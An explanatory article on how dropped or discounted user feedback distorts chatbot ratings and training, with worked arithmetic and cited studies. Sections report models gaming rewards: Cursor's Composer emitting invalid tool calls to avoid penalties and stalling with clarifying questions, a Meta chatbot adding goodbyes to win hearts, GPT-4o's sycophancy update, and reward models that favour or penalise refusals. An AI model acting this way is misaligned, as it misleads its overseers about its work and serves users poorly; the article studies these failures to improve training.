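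The standard Bradley–Terry model can't represent a "tie" or "both bad" vote, because it predicts only which response wins. Analysts often drop these votes, which can discard a lot of data. In one public dataset of Chatbot Arena conversations, 29.4% of the comparisons had no winner, according to *TODO* (2024). Chen and colleagues instead counted each such vote as half a win for both models when calculating ratings. This keeps the vote but treats two bad answers the same as two equally good ones.

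Dropping votes for neither model makes differences between models look larger. If 400 people prefer model A, 300 prefer model B and 300 choose neither, A wins 57% of the votes that remain. If the 300 are instead counted as ties, each worth half a win to both models, A's share is 55%. The distortion is likely to be greatest for closely matched models, because *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that they tie more often in Chatbot Arena data. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) reports that ties were also about 1.4 times as likely on the easiest questions, probably because almost any model can answer them.

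A "both are bad" vote is also a complaint, and dropping it removes evidence of faults that the two models share. Suppose voters compare 500 pairs of poems and 500 pairs of expense totals. They reject both poems in 10 comparisons, but they reject both totals in 400 because the models keep leaving out hotel bills. If the developer drops these votes, expense totals fall from half of the data to 17% (100 of 590 comparisons). A reward model trained on the remaining data would get few examples of the task at which the models fail most often, and in most of those examples at least one total would be acceptable.

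Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, developed a model that uses these votes. It adds an imaginary "bad" competitor with a fixed score of zero. If the two real models have scores a and b on a prompt, then

P(both are bad) = 1 / (1 + e^a + e^b).

When both answers score 0, a third of voters should reject both, compared with only about 6% when both score 2. Bradley–Terry can't distinguish these cases because it uses only the difference between the scores, which is zero in each. Including the votes that reject both answers therefore makes each score a measure of absolute quality as well as a comparison.

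However, the measure can shift when voters' standards change. Chen and colleagues examined pairs of models whose versions had not changed. In fourteen pairs that people judged often in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, with an increase in every pair. Over the first eight months of 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes with a winner stayed flat across all the unchanged pairs. A developer who kept only the votes with a winner would have missed users' growing dissatisfaction.

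The researchers attribute the rise mainly to the voters. The same voters became harsher over time, newcomers were harsher from their first vote, and measured changes in the prompts, the models and the website did not explain the trend. The data can't show whether people expected more or just looked more closely. A developer who tracked these votes for a single model could wrongly conclude that it had deteriorated. Of the 18 unchanged models judged most often, 17 would have seemed to get worse. Chen and colleagues suggest asking voters both which answer is better and whether each is acceptable, which would record complaints while still comparing the answers.

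### Worst-case bounds

The examples so far assume that r1 and r0 are known. A developer with 16 thumbs-ups and 20 thumbs-downs from 1,000 responses doesn't know either. The true satisfaction rate could be 80%, if 2% of satisfied users' ratings and 10% of dissatisfied users' ratings arrive. It could also be 50%, if those rates are 3.2% and 4%, or 20%, if they are 8% and 2.5%. All three cases would produce the same 36 ratings. Morandi and Viswanathan describe this problem as two equations with three unknowns.

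One response is to work out what the ratings show without any assumption about the silent users. In the example, 964 responses have no recorded rating. If all of those users were dissatisfied, the satisfaction rate would be 16 in 1,000, or 1.6%. If they were all satisfied, it would be 980 in 1,000, or 98%. The truth could lie anywhere between. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach in 1989 for surveys with missing answers. In general,

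lowest possible satisfaction = positive ratings / all responses,

highest possible satisfaction = (positive ratings + responses without a rating) / all responses.

The gap between the lowest and highest possible rates of user dissatisfaction equals the share of responses without a rating, so a larger sample doesn't narrow it unless users rate a larger share of responses.

*Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) applies the same reasoning to election polls. For a New York Times/Siena College poll in mid-2024, interviewers called more than 113,000 voters and 1,532 took part, a response rate of about 1.4%. The published margin of error was 2.8 percentage points, which covers only random sampling error. With no assumption about the voters who didn't respond, the paper's formula gives a margin of about 49 points.

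The main objection to the method is that these ranges are so wide. Manski recounts in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) that William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey suggested a similar worst-case analysis for surveys in 1954, but that Cochran later decided the resulting errors were too large to be useful. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) makes the related point that worst-case bounds on treatment effects often can't show whether a treatment helps or harms.

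Manski replies that a wide range is an honest account of weak data. Analysts can narrow it by adding assumptions, but stronger assumptions make the conclusions less credible, which he calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends adding assumptions one at a time and reporting how much each narrows the range. The table shows this for the 1,000 responses, first with all 20 thumbs-downs and then with the five that remain after filtering. The true satisfaction rate is 80% in both cases.

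| Assumption about dissatisfied users' ratings | Possible satisfaction, 20 thumbs-downs | Possible satisfaction, 5 thumbs-downs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6–98% | 1.6–99.5% |
| At least as likely to arrive as satisfied users' | 44–98% | 76–99.5% |
| 1.5 to 6 times as likely to arrive | 55–83% | 83–95% |
| Equally likely to arrive | 44% | 76% |

The third assumption uses the range that Morandi and Viswanathan consider typical. With the unfiltered ratings, it narrows the estimate to a 28-point range that includes the true value. With the filtered ratings, the estimated range is even narrower but excludes the true value. The assumption was accurate about how readily users click the buttons, but the filter removed so many thumbs-downs that dissatisfied users' ratings were only 1.25 times as likely to arrive as satisfied users'. A developer who didn't know about the filter would have no reason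 to doubt the result.

Developers can't use worst-case bounds to rank versions either, at least when few people rate. Two versions with ratings on 4% of their responses would each have a range 96 points wide, and the ranges would almost entirely overlap. To choose between them, the developer has to assume something about how the losses compare. The simplest assumption is that r1/r0 is the same for both. The versions with different rates of crashes and flattery violate that assumption, and the developer couldn't tell from their recorded complaints alone.

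## What does a model learn when its failures are left out of training?

In the cases so far, lost complaints distorted measurements of a model, but the model itself stayed the same. During training, the model changes in response to the data, so a kind of failure that is never penalized can become more common.

The code-editor company Cursor described such a case in 2026 in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues. Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, partly on live use. Composer works through tool calls, which are structured requests to read a file, run a command or edit code. In a cycle of about five hours, Cursor collects sessions with the current version, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the model, tests it for regressions and releases the result. In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, this training made edits 2.28% more likely to stay in the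 user's code and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

Cursor at first discarded Composer's training examples if they contained an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those examples never brought a negative reward. Discarding them looks like ordinary data cleaning, since an invalid call reveals little about how well a model programs. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the examples and counting them as failures. Jackson and colleagues call the invalid calls deliberate, but training could have produced them without anything like intent, because attempts at hard tasks mostly brought penalties and invalid calls brought none.

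Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Cursor hadn't discarded anything in this case, but part of the reward depended on the edits the model made, so code it never wrote couldn't lower its score. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed. Cursor noticed through monitoring that Composer was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

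A developer who looked only at the quality of the edits could have missed this. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks and solves 90% of the 60 easy ones and 30% of the 40 hard ones. It solves 66 tasks, so 66% of its edits succeed. If it starts answering every hard request with a question and never makes the edit, its success rate on edits rises to 90%, but it solves only 54 tasks.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with among real users than in a simulated test, and that each attempt serves as a bug report. This is true only if the users' annoyance reaches the developer. When Cursor discarded the examples with broken calls, it also discarded whatever the model could have learned from those users' reactions.

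### The arithmetic of avoidance

Suppose that a success earns +1 and a failure −1, and that the model succeeds on a given task with probability p. An attempt is then worth, on average,

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1.

If a success is worth 1 and a failure is worth −1, an attempt with probability p of success is worth 2p − 1 on average. A broken call that causes the example to be discarded is worth 0, because the example has no effect on training. Avoiding the task therefore scores higher on average whenever p is below one half. At a 30% chance of success, for example, an attempt is worth −0.4. If the developer counts the broken call as a failure, it is worth −1, and an attempt with any chance of success is better.

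Harsher penalties make avoidance more attractive as long as the loophole exists. If a failure loses 3 points instead of 1, avoidance scores better than trying on every task with less than a 75% chance of success. Many training methods also subtract the average reward from each response's reward, so that only better-than-average responses become more likely. If the model succeeds on 70% of tasks, its average reward is 0.4, and discarding then favours avoidance on any task with less than a 70% chance of success.

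Clarifying questions are harder to deal with because some are useful. If the user's answer would raise the chance of success from 30% to 90%, asking first and editing afterwards is worth 0.8. A flat penalty would discourage useful questions too, so the developer needs a reward that depends on whether the task eventually gets done.

A small example shows how penalties shift a model's behaviour. On one hard task, a model can make a small edit, rewrite the whole file or emit a broken call. A softmax policy gives each action a score z and chooses it with a probability proportional to e^z. Say the probabilities start at 45%, 45% and 10%, and each kind of edit succeeds a quarter of the time, so that its average reward is −0.5. In a basic policy-gradient method, which adjusts the scores in the direction that raises the expected reward, the average update is

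change in an action's score = step size × its probability × (its average reward − average reward over all actions).

At the start, the average over all actions is −0.45. With a step size of 1, the broken call's score rises by 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.045, and each edit's score falls by 0.45 × 0.05 = 0.0225. The shift speeds up as broken calls become more common, and they pass 50% after 19 updates.

| Action | Probability at the start | After 20 updates, broken calls discarded | After 20 updates, broken calls counted as failures |
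|---|---|---|---|
| Small edit | 45% | 21% | 48% |
| Rewrite | 45% | 21% | 48% |
| Broken call | 10% | 58% | 4% |

The broken call never earns a positive reward, but it becomes more likely because the penalties make the edits less likely and the three probabilities must add up to 100%.

This is an illustration, not Cursor's published algorithm. Jackson and colleagues don't give the reward values or the update rule for live training. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a policy-gradient method for training on simulated coding tasks. The method samples several attempts at each task and adds penalties for poor tool calls, such as creating to-do items and leaving them unfinished.

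### Leaving out unfinished answers

Researchers have tested something close to Cursor's filter on models that reason at length before answering. Training sets a maximum length, and a response that reaches it is cut off before the model has stated a result. The developer can count the response as a failure or "mask" it, which excludes it from the update.

The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compares three rules for how training treats answers cut off at a length limit, using a 7-billion-parameter model and a limit of about 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). When cut-off answers counted as failures, overall accuracy in training rose, although accuracy among finished answers fell sharply at first. When the researchers left cut-off answers out, more answers got cut off and overall accuracy fell, while accuracy among finished answers kept rising. Judging the rules by finished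 answers alone would therefore have favored the one that lowered overall accuracy.

Under the third rule, cut-off answers didn't affect the update directly but still counted as zeros in the average against which the others were judged. Overall accuracy rose in this case too, probably because counting the zeros makes training favour finishing. If three out of ten answers are right, three are wrong and four are cut off, and a right answer earns 1 point, the finished answers average 0.5. Relative to that average, the right answers gain 1.5 points in total and the wrong ones lose 1.5, so finishing brings no net benefit. When the cut-off answers count as zeros, the average drops to 0.3, so the right answers gain 2.1 points and the wrong ones lose only 0.9.

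*Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that masking cut-off answers made coding models' answers grow longer, towards the length limit. Masking 30% of the eligible answers lengthened them about as fast as masking all of them. If lost complaints work the same way, filtering out a minority of the complaints about a fault could still cause much of the harm of filtering out all of them. Masking every cut-off answer brought quick gains, then a rapid decline. The most stable rule masked only some of the cut-off answers, and none that were repetitive or known to be wrong.

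Masking cut-off answers has helped some other teams. *DAPO* (2025) found that it stabilized training and improved results, and argued that sound reasoning shouldn't be penalized just for being long. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), masking helped in the earlier stages of training, but counting cut-off answers as failures worked better in the last stage, which had a limit of about 32,000 tokens. Cursor saw no benefit from masking in small-scale tests and decided against it.

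These results are easier to reconcile if whether penalizing cut-off answers helps depends on how reliably a cut-off indicates failure. Many answers cut off by a short limit were probably heading toward a correct result, so penalizing them adds noise, while a larger share of those cut off by a long limit have probably gone wrong. A developer faces a similar choice with angry or vague complaints. Discarding them removes some unfair judgements but also reduces the penalty for whatever tends to provoke them.

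### Training on hearts

Composer learned to escape penalties. In the study by Han and colleagues, Meta trained a chatbot on users' heart emojis, a signal that contained no penalties.

The researchers first checked which reactions were associated with users coming back. They counted a user as retained if the user was active between 8 and 14 days after their first day, and fitted a logistic regression that controlled for factors such as the number of prompts on the first day. A rise of 10 percentage points in a user's first-day rate of a reaction was associated with the odds of retention being multiplied by 1.08 for hearts, 1.05 for thumbs-up and 0.93 for thumbs-down. Meta chose hearts because they had the strongest positive association with retention, were common enough and were easy to interpret.

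Thumbs-down was also available, but Meta didn't choose it as the training signal. By this measure, thumbs-down was nearly as informative as hearts, since multiplying the odds by 0.93 changes them about as much as dividing them by 1.08. The regression can't show that either reaction reflects answer quality, because people who already like a product may both send hearts and return.

Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received a heart, so Han and colleagues raised the share to 10% in their training set of one million examples. The resulting reward model was good at predicting hearts. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in the rate of hearts that Meta had measured in A/B tests. But it was poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones.

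Meta then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight of the heart reward. The weights for helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3.

| | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart rate in the A/B test | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Approximate hearts per million responses | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
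| Follow-up questions | – | about half as many | about half as many |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |

The smaller gain is uncertain, even with at least a million prompts per version. Its 95% confidence interval runs from less than 1% to about 19%, compared with 19% to 37% for the larger gain.

The chatbot said goodbye more often because users tend to send hearts at the end of a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. The reward model learned this association, and training then made the chatbot say goodbye whether or not the user was leaving. The version with the highest weight sometimes repeated its goodbye in every message when the user typed gibberish or just "ok".

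Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% at the lower weight and 16% at the higher one. These percentages are hard to interpret because only differences between Bradley–Terry scores are meaningful. If Meta didn't rescale the scores, a gap of 0.07 implies that annotators would prefer the original version's response about 52% of the time, and a gap of 0.25 implies about 56%. The loss was therefore small at the lower weight and noticeable at the higher one.

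A user whom the chatbot dismissed mid-conversation had no way to affect this reward. Suppose an unwanted goodbye raises the chance of a heart from 0.1% to 0.2% and also leads 5% of users to press thumbs-down. The heart data labels a thumbs-down the same as silence, so the goodbye looks like an improvement. If a heart counted as +1 and a thumbs-down as −1, the goodbye would look like a serious mistake.

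The comparison shows that a stronger reward for hearts produced more farewells and fewer questions. Composer had instead asked more questions, because in its case they carried little penalty. The experiment doesn't show that including thumbs-downs would have prevented the farewells, because none of the three versions used them, and users may have found the farewells odd but not worth a click. The researchers limited the problem by lowering the weight on hearts, and suggested rewarding hearts only for responses that also score well on helpfulness.

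### Successes, failures or both

Neither company trained otherwise identical models with and without negative examples. Academic researchers have made this comparison using mathematics and logic problems, where a program can check every answer.

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained models on 7,500 mathematics problems. The model produced eight answers to each problem, and a checker scored correct answers +1 and wrong ones −1. One version learned only from the correct answers, another only from the wrong ones, and others from both. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with different models and added logic puzzles that those models could hardly solve before training. The table shows the percentage of problems solved. "Best of 256" means that at least one of 256 tries was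 correct.

| Study, model and test | Before training | Successes only | Failures only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH, one try | 63.2 | 74.1 | 75.7 | 76.3 |
| Zhu, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH, best of 256 | 96.9 | 91.2 | 96.9 | 95.5 |
| Zhu, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2025, one try | 6.1 | 11.6 | 10.0 | 10.3 |
| Zhu, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2025, best of 256 | 46.7 | 43.3 | 53.3 | 50.0 |
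| Wu, Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500, one try | 40.8 | 70.3 | 68.7 | 71.0 |
| Wu, Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic puzzles | 1.5 | 24.8 | 1.5 | 42.6 |
| Wu, Llama-3.1-8B, SynLogic puzzles | 0.8 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 21.0 |

On the mathematics tests, training on successes alone raised first-try accuracy about as much as training on both successes and failures. But when given 256 tries at each MATH problem, the model trained only on successes solved fewer problems than it had before this training, because it now put too much probability on the solutions that had been rewarded. The gaps on AIME 2025 are less reliable, since that test has only 30 problems and the largest gap at 256 tries is three problems.

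This suggests that leaving failures out of a chatbot's training may do little visible harm to its first answer. The harm would show up when a user rejects that answer and asks for another, because the model has fewer alternatives to offer.

Zhu and colleagues explain the success of failures-only training with the same mathematics as the three-action example. A penalty lowers the score of the option the model chose and raises the scores of the others in proportion to their current probabilities. This helped in their experiment because a bad alternative would receive its own penalty as soon as the model tried it. Composer's broken calls received no penalty, so penalizing failed edits could make broken calls more likely.

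This also explains why penalties alone failed on the logic puzzles. Penalizing wrong answers makes the right one more likely if the model already gives the right approach a reasonable chance. But when a model almost never solves a puzzle, the alternatives are mostly wrong too, so penalties alone don't help it improve. Wu and colleagues got substantial gains on these puzzles by training on successes alone, and much larger gains by adding failures. So on unfamiliar tasks, the models learned nothing without successes and much less than they could have without failures.

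Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B-Base on successes only in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, and its answers became shorter until it guessed results without working them out. When they trained it on failures only, it sometimes produced garbled text. Another model got worse with either kind alone and improved only with both. In their tests, a mathematics model did best when successes had half the weight of failures. Zhu and colleagues gave successes a tenth of the weight of failures, which matched or beat ordinary training on most of their measures.

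### From checked answers to complaints

These experiments remove either every failure or none, whereas filters and silent users remove some kinds of complaint more than others. The masking experiments are closer to this uneven loss. Most users also give no label, unlike a checker, which labels every answer, so it is risky to treat an answer without a complaint as a success.

*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) deals with this last problem. A program that fails a test is certainly wrong, but one that passes a handful of tests may still be wrong. In the researchers' data, between 20% and 67% of the programs that passed the available tests were incorrect, depending on the benchmark and the model. They therefore penalized known failures and gave no reward for passing. Across five benchmarks, this raised the share of problems that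 the larger of their two models solved within 16 tries from 44.9% to 52.1%. A standard method that treated every pass as a success raised it to 48.3%.

The experiment in this study that most resembles user feedback had a language model look for errors in mathematical solutions. When it reported an error, it was right about 96–97% of the time, but it found only 9–13% of the wrong solutions. User complaints may be similarly reliable but incomplete, since few users complain, and Liu and colleagues found that most negative feedback in chat logs followed an unsatisfying answer. The smaller model improved only from 73.8% to 75.3%, and the larger from 74.4% to 76.5%, slightly less than the 77.0% it reached with the standard method. Both models were already good at these problems, so the missing error reports may not be the only reason the gains were small.

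The method also needs at least one passing answer to each question, which complaints don't supply. Xu and colleagues had the model answer each question many times and ignored the failures whenever none of its answers passed, because penalties alone would have given the model no useful direction. A chatbot user normally sees one answer, so a developer with a log of complaints would have to generate more answers to the same prompts and find some way to check them.

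A model can learn from failed attempts even if it isn't penalized for them. Agents, models that carry out tasks in many steps, fail so often that training only on successes can waste most of the data. Ding (2026) notes in *AgentHER* that GPT-4o completed only 14–20% of the tasks on WebArena, a test of using websites. Ding's method relabels a failed run as a success at a different goal that it did achieve. If an agent was asked to book the cheapest hotel but booked the nearest one, the run becomes an example of how to book the nearest hotel. Adding such examples improved results by 7.6–11.4% over training on successes alone. But relabelling doesn't teach the model that it got the original request wrong, as a complaint would.

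Larger models can learn even from imitating failures. In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model solved 16.1% of its test tasks after training on 2,500 failed runs by DeepSeek-V3.2. The same model solved 15.4% after training on 8,100 successful runs by Claude Opus 4.6, and 20.6% after training on 8,100 successful runs by DeepSeek-V3.2. An 8-billion-parameter model gained much less from the failed runs and solved 3.5%. A failed run can contain many sensible steps. The chatbot that left out the hotel bill, for example, may have added up everything else correctly. Discarding a failed answer, or treating every part of it as bad, wastes the information in its correct parts.

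The evidence from real complaints is weaker than the results with checked answers. When Liu and colleagues trained models on feedback they had detected in conversations, the models improved on MTBench, a test of multi-turn conversation, but not on a harder benchmark. They also had a stronger model rewrite the criticized answers using the user's feedback, and this wasn't necessarily better than having it answer again without the feedback. So a developer that recovered its lost complaints might gain less than the mathematics experiments suggest, particularly if the complaints show that an answer was bad but not how to improve it.

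## When is it right to discount a complaint?

A developer that recovered every lost complaint would know how satisfied its users were, but not necessarily how good its model was. Suppose the user with the month of expenses hopes to stay under a budget. This time the chatbot includes the hotel bill, and the user presses thumbs-down because the total is over the limit. The rating is sincere, but a reward model trained on many like it would learn to score welcome totals above correct ones. The developer would do better to discount this complaint, which means giving it little or no weight after receiving it. It is hard to recognise such complaints without also dismissing justified ones.

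### Complaints about refusals and unwelcome answers

Users dislike refusals, including ones that spare them a false answer. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people 18 questions each, with an AI system's responses. Some responses were correct and others were made up. In four of the five groups, two or four of the 18 were refusals. Participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Correct answers scored about 0.75 points higher than made-up ones, and the two kinds together averaged about 1.9 points more than refusals. Participants could tell that the made-up answers were less accurate but still preferred them to a refusal.

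If a developer used these ratings as rewards, a model would never gain by admitting ignorance, because even an answer certain to be wrong would earn more on average than a refusal. But the experiment may exaggerate the problem. The participants hadn't chosen the questions, and nothing depended on the answers. Every question also had a known answer, so each refusal withheld an answer the system could have given.

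Users' reactions to a refusal also depend on how the chatbot refuses. When refusals were rare, adding a short reason raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. When refusals were twice as common, it rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could have been chance. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) also found that direct refusals drew the worst reactions and partial compliance the mildest. How the chatbot responded explained about 22% of the variation in people's views of whether a response was ethically appropriate, while the intent of the person asking explained 0.04%. A thumbs-down on a refusal is therefore better evidence about how the chatbot refused than about whether it should have. A developer can discount the complaint when deciding what the chatbot should refuse and still use it when deciding how refusals should be worded.

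Refusals also drive some users away. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) compared cases in which the same model refused or answered nearly identical prompts. In 7 of 13 combinations of model and dataset, a refusal lowered the chance that the user sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. Kireyev also cites an analysis of Chatbot Arena votes by Pasch (2025), in which refusing on ethical grounds cut a model's share of wins from 36% to 8%. Neither result separates justified refusals from mistaken ones, so some of those users had good reason to leave.

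The same bias can make users reward a bad answer. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality than other responses, although the sycophantic ones made people less willing to repair personal conflicts.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that caused it to flatter users. OpenAI says the updated model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably made the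 sycophancy worse.

A new signal can have this effect even if the old one stays the same. Suppose the primary reward scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while user ratings put the flattering answer 2 points ahead. If the primary reward has 80% of the weight and user ratings have 20%, the honest answer wins by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points. If the split is 60% to 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.2. OpenAI hasn't published its weights, so these numbers are only illustrative.

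OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good, and in A/B tests users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the version because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation republished by Khaleej Times, reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the version too eager to validate users and set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. Employees also told the New York Times that users were more likely to come back to this version daily. According to The Decoder's summary of the investigation, management approved the release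 to prioritise engagement.

Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone deleted complaints, though the case is sometimes taken as a warning about missing ones. The new reward signal included thumbs-downs, and OpenAI still says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The problem was that people who enjoyed the flattery had nothing to complain about. Even if every user had rated every response and every rating had reached the data, the ratings could still have favoured the flattering version. OpenAI also received the testers' doubts, but gave them less weight than the users' approval.

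User feedback also helped expose the mistake, so users' opinions still had value. The rollout finished on Friday, April 25, and OpenAI spent the next two days watching early use and internal signals, including user feedback. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model, and on Monday it began returning users to the earlier version. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let doubts about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good.

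### Approval of potentially harmful conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic and academic researchers, examined which kinds of conversations users approve of. It looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning that they could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own moral judgements, or lead the user to act against their values. For example, Claude might confirm that a user's partner is manipulative after hearing one side of the story, or write a confrontational message that the user sends unchanged.

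The researchers analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then graded the rest from "none" to "severe" for each type of distortion. More than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's grade, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale, so the rates are approximate. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations. Anthropic puts the rates for moral judgements and actions at about 1 in 2,100 and 1 in 6,000.

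To study approval, the researchers applied the same grading to a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For each group, they compared the share of ratings that were thumbs-ups with the share in the whole sample.

| Conversations in the rated sample | Distorted beliefs | Distorted moral judgements | Distorted actions |
|---|---|---|---|
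| Moderate or severe potential | above baseline | above baseline | above baseline |
| Signs that the distortion had happened | above baseline | well below baseline | well below baseline |

The second row covers conversations in which, for example, a user reported sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretted it. Part of the drop in positive ratings follows from how the researchers identified these cases. Sharma and colleagues point out that the signs of distorted judgements and actions often included expressions of regret, and someone who has just written "I should have listened to my own intuition" is unlikely to press thumbs-up. The drop therefore does not by itself show that people rate advice more accurately once they have lived with the results.

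The result for beliefs is more troubling for developers who hope to solve the problem by asking for ratings later. Users who had adopted a false belief, and in some cases acted on it, still gave above-average ratings. They had no complaint because they didn't know anything was wrong.

These are correlations, and each rating applied to a whole conversation. The data can't show how the same users would have rated a more careful response. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't. Even so, if users had noticed and disliked this kind of response, the ratings should have been lower.

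Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model would favour disempowering responses, as users apparently did. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to invite such responses, generated 32 responses to each, and selected among them using a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. Selecting more strongly for high scores did not change the rate of disempowering responses much. This reward model was less biased than the raw ratings seemed to be, but it did little to prevent disempowering responses. To discourage them, a developer would need another signal that sometimes outweighed user satisfaction.

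### Correcting for complaints about refusals

When Meta trained its chatbot on users' heart emojis, Han and colleagues found that their reward model sometimes penalised valid refusals, because users rarely react positively to refusals and a missing heart counted against a response. They used a small safety classifier to filter out the examples that taught this bias, but it helped only marginally. This may be because users tend to give hearts to warm, encouraging messages, which refusals seldom resemble.

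They decided to leave the data largely unfiltered and use a separate safety reward to counter the bias. This kept the users' reactions intact and made the conflict between the two goals visible, but the safety reward did not fully counter the bias. Safety scores fell by similar amounts in both versions of the chatbot trained on heart reactions.

A more targeted correction had a much larger effect in another study. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) trained a reward model on users' replies to chatbot responses, taken from a public collection of conversations. A language model sorted these replies by how satisfied the user seemed, then checked the negative ones for objections to a justified refusal. The researchers corrected about 572 such examples out of 186,000 (0.3%) and compared the resulting reward model with one trained without this step. The table shows how often each model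 preferred the better of two responses.

| Type of test | With the correction | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive requests that a chatbot should refuse | 90.4% | 28.5% |
| Harmless requests that it should answer | 72.0% | 97.0% |
| Ordinary chat | 79.3% | 80.0% |
| Mathematics | 75.6% | 74.6% |
| Code | 65.8% | 64.8% |

Without the correction, the reward model usually scored an answer above a justified refusal. With it, the model made that mistake much less often but more often scored a refusal above a harmless, helpful answer. Accuracy averaged over the two kinds of request rose from 63% to 81%, so the correction was worthwhile if both errors matter equally. But a chatbot trained on these scores might refuse too many harmless requests, and its users would have good reason to complain.

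The two studies don't show why one correction worked so much better than the other. Peng and colleagues corrected labels based on written objections, while Meta removed examples from a dataset in which most responses had received no reaction. Both results suggest checking whether a rule for discounting feedback does any damage, as well as whether it removes the bias it targets.

### Criteria for discounting feedback

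The best reason to discount a complaint is that someone has checked the response and found that the alleged fault isn't there. If a user writes "you left out the hotel, you useless machine", a reviewer can add up the bills to see whether the total includes the hotel. The user's tone, whether rude or polite, has no bearing on whether the total is correct.

The reviewer also needs to find out which response the user was reacting to, because even a justified complaint can teach a model the wrong lesson if it is attached to the wrong response. Nie and colleagues found that their predictors of users' reactions relied too heavily on satisfaction expressed earlier in the conversation. Users also often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question but gave one to the concrete answer that followed, so the thumbs-up predictor favoured long answers over questions.

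Not every complaint can be checked, and checks can be wrong. The decision then depends on how likely the complaint is to be justified and on what the developer will use it for. Let q be the chance that it is justified, a the cost of ignoring a justified complaint and b the cost of acting on an unjustified one. Ignoring it has the lower expected cost when

q × a < (1 − q) × b, or equivalently q < b / (a + b).

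In training, counting an unjustified complaint might be about as harmful as ignoring a justified one, so the developer would leave out complaints that are less than 50% likely to be justified. In monitoring, acting on a complaint may take only ten minutes of an engineer's time. If missing a real fault is 19 times as bad as wasting those ten minutes, the engineer should look into any complaint with more than a 5% chance of being justified. The developer could reasonably leave a complaint between those two thresholds out of the reward and still count it on the monitoring chart.

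For the same reason, developers should keep the complaints they discount and the reason for each decision, as far as privacy rules allow. The comparison in *WildReward* was possible because the researchers could train on the data both with and without their correction. If they had deleted the original labels, they could have reported the gain on justified refusals without discovering the loss on harmless requests.

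Disputed cases should go to reviewers who don't know which version of the model produced the response. Someone who has spent months working on the new version may be inclined to defend it. Some language models have favoured answers from their own model family, which suggests that automated reviewers need the same precaution. Nahar and colleagues hid the AI companies' logos from their participants to avoid this kind of bias. It would also help if reviewers judged the response before reading the complaint, then checked whether the user had spotted something they had missed.

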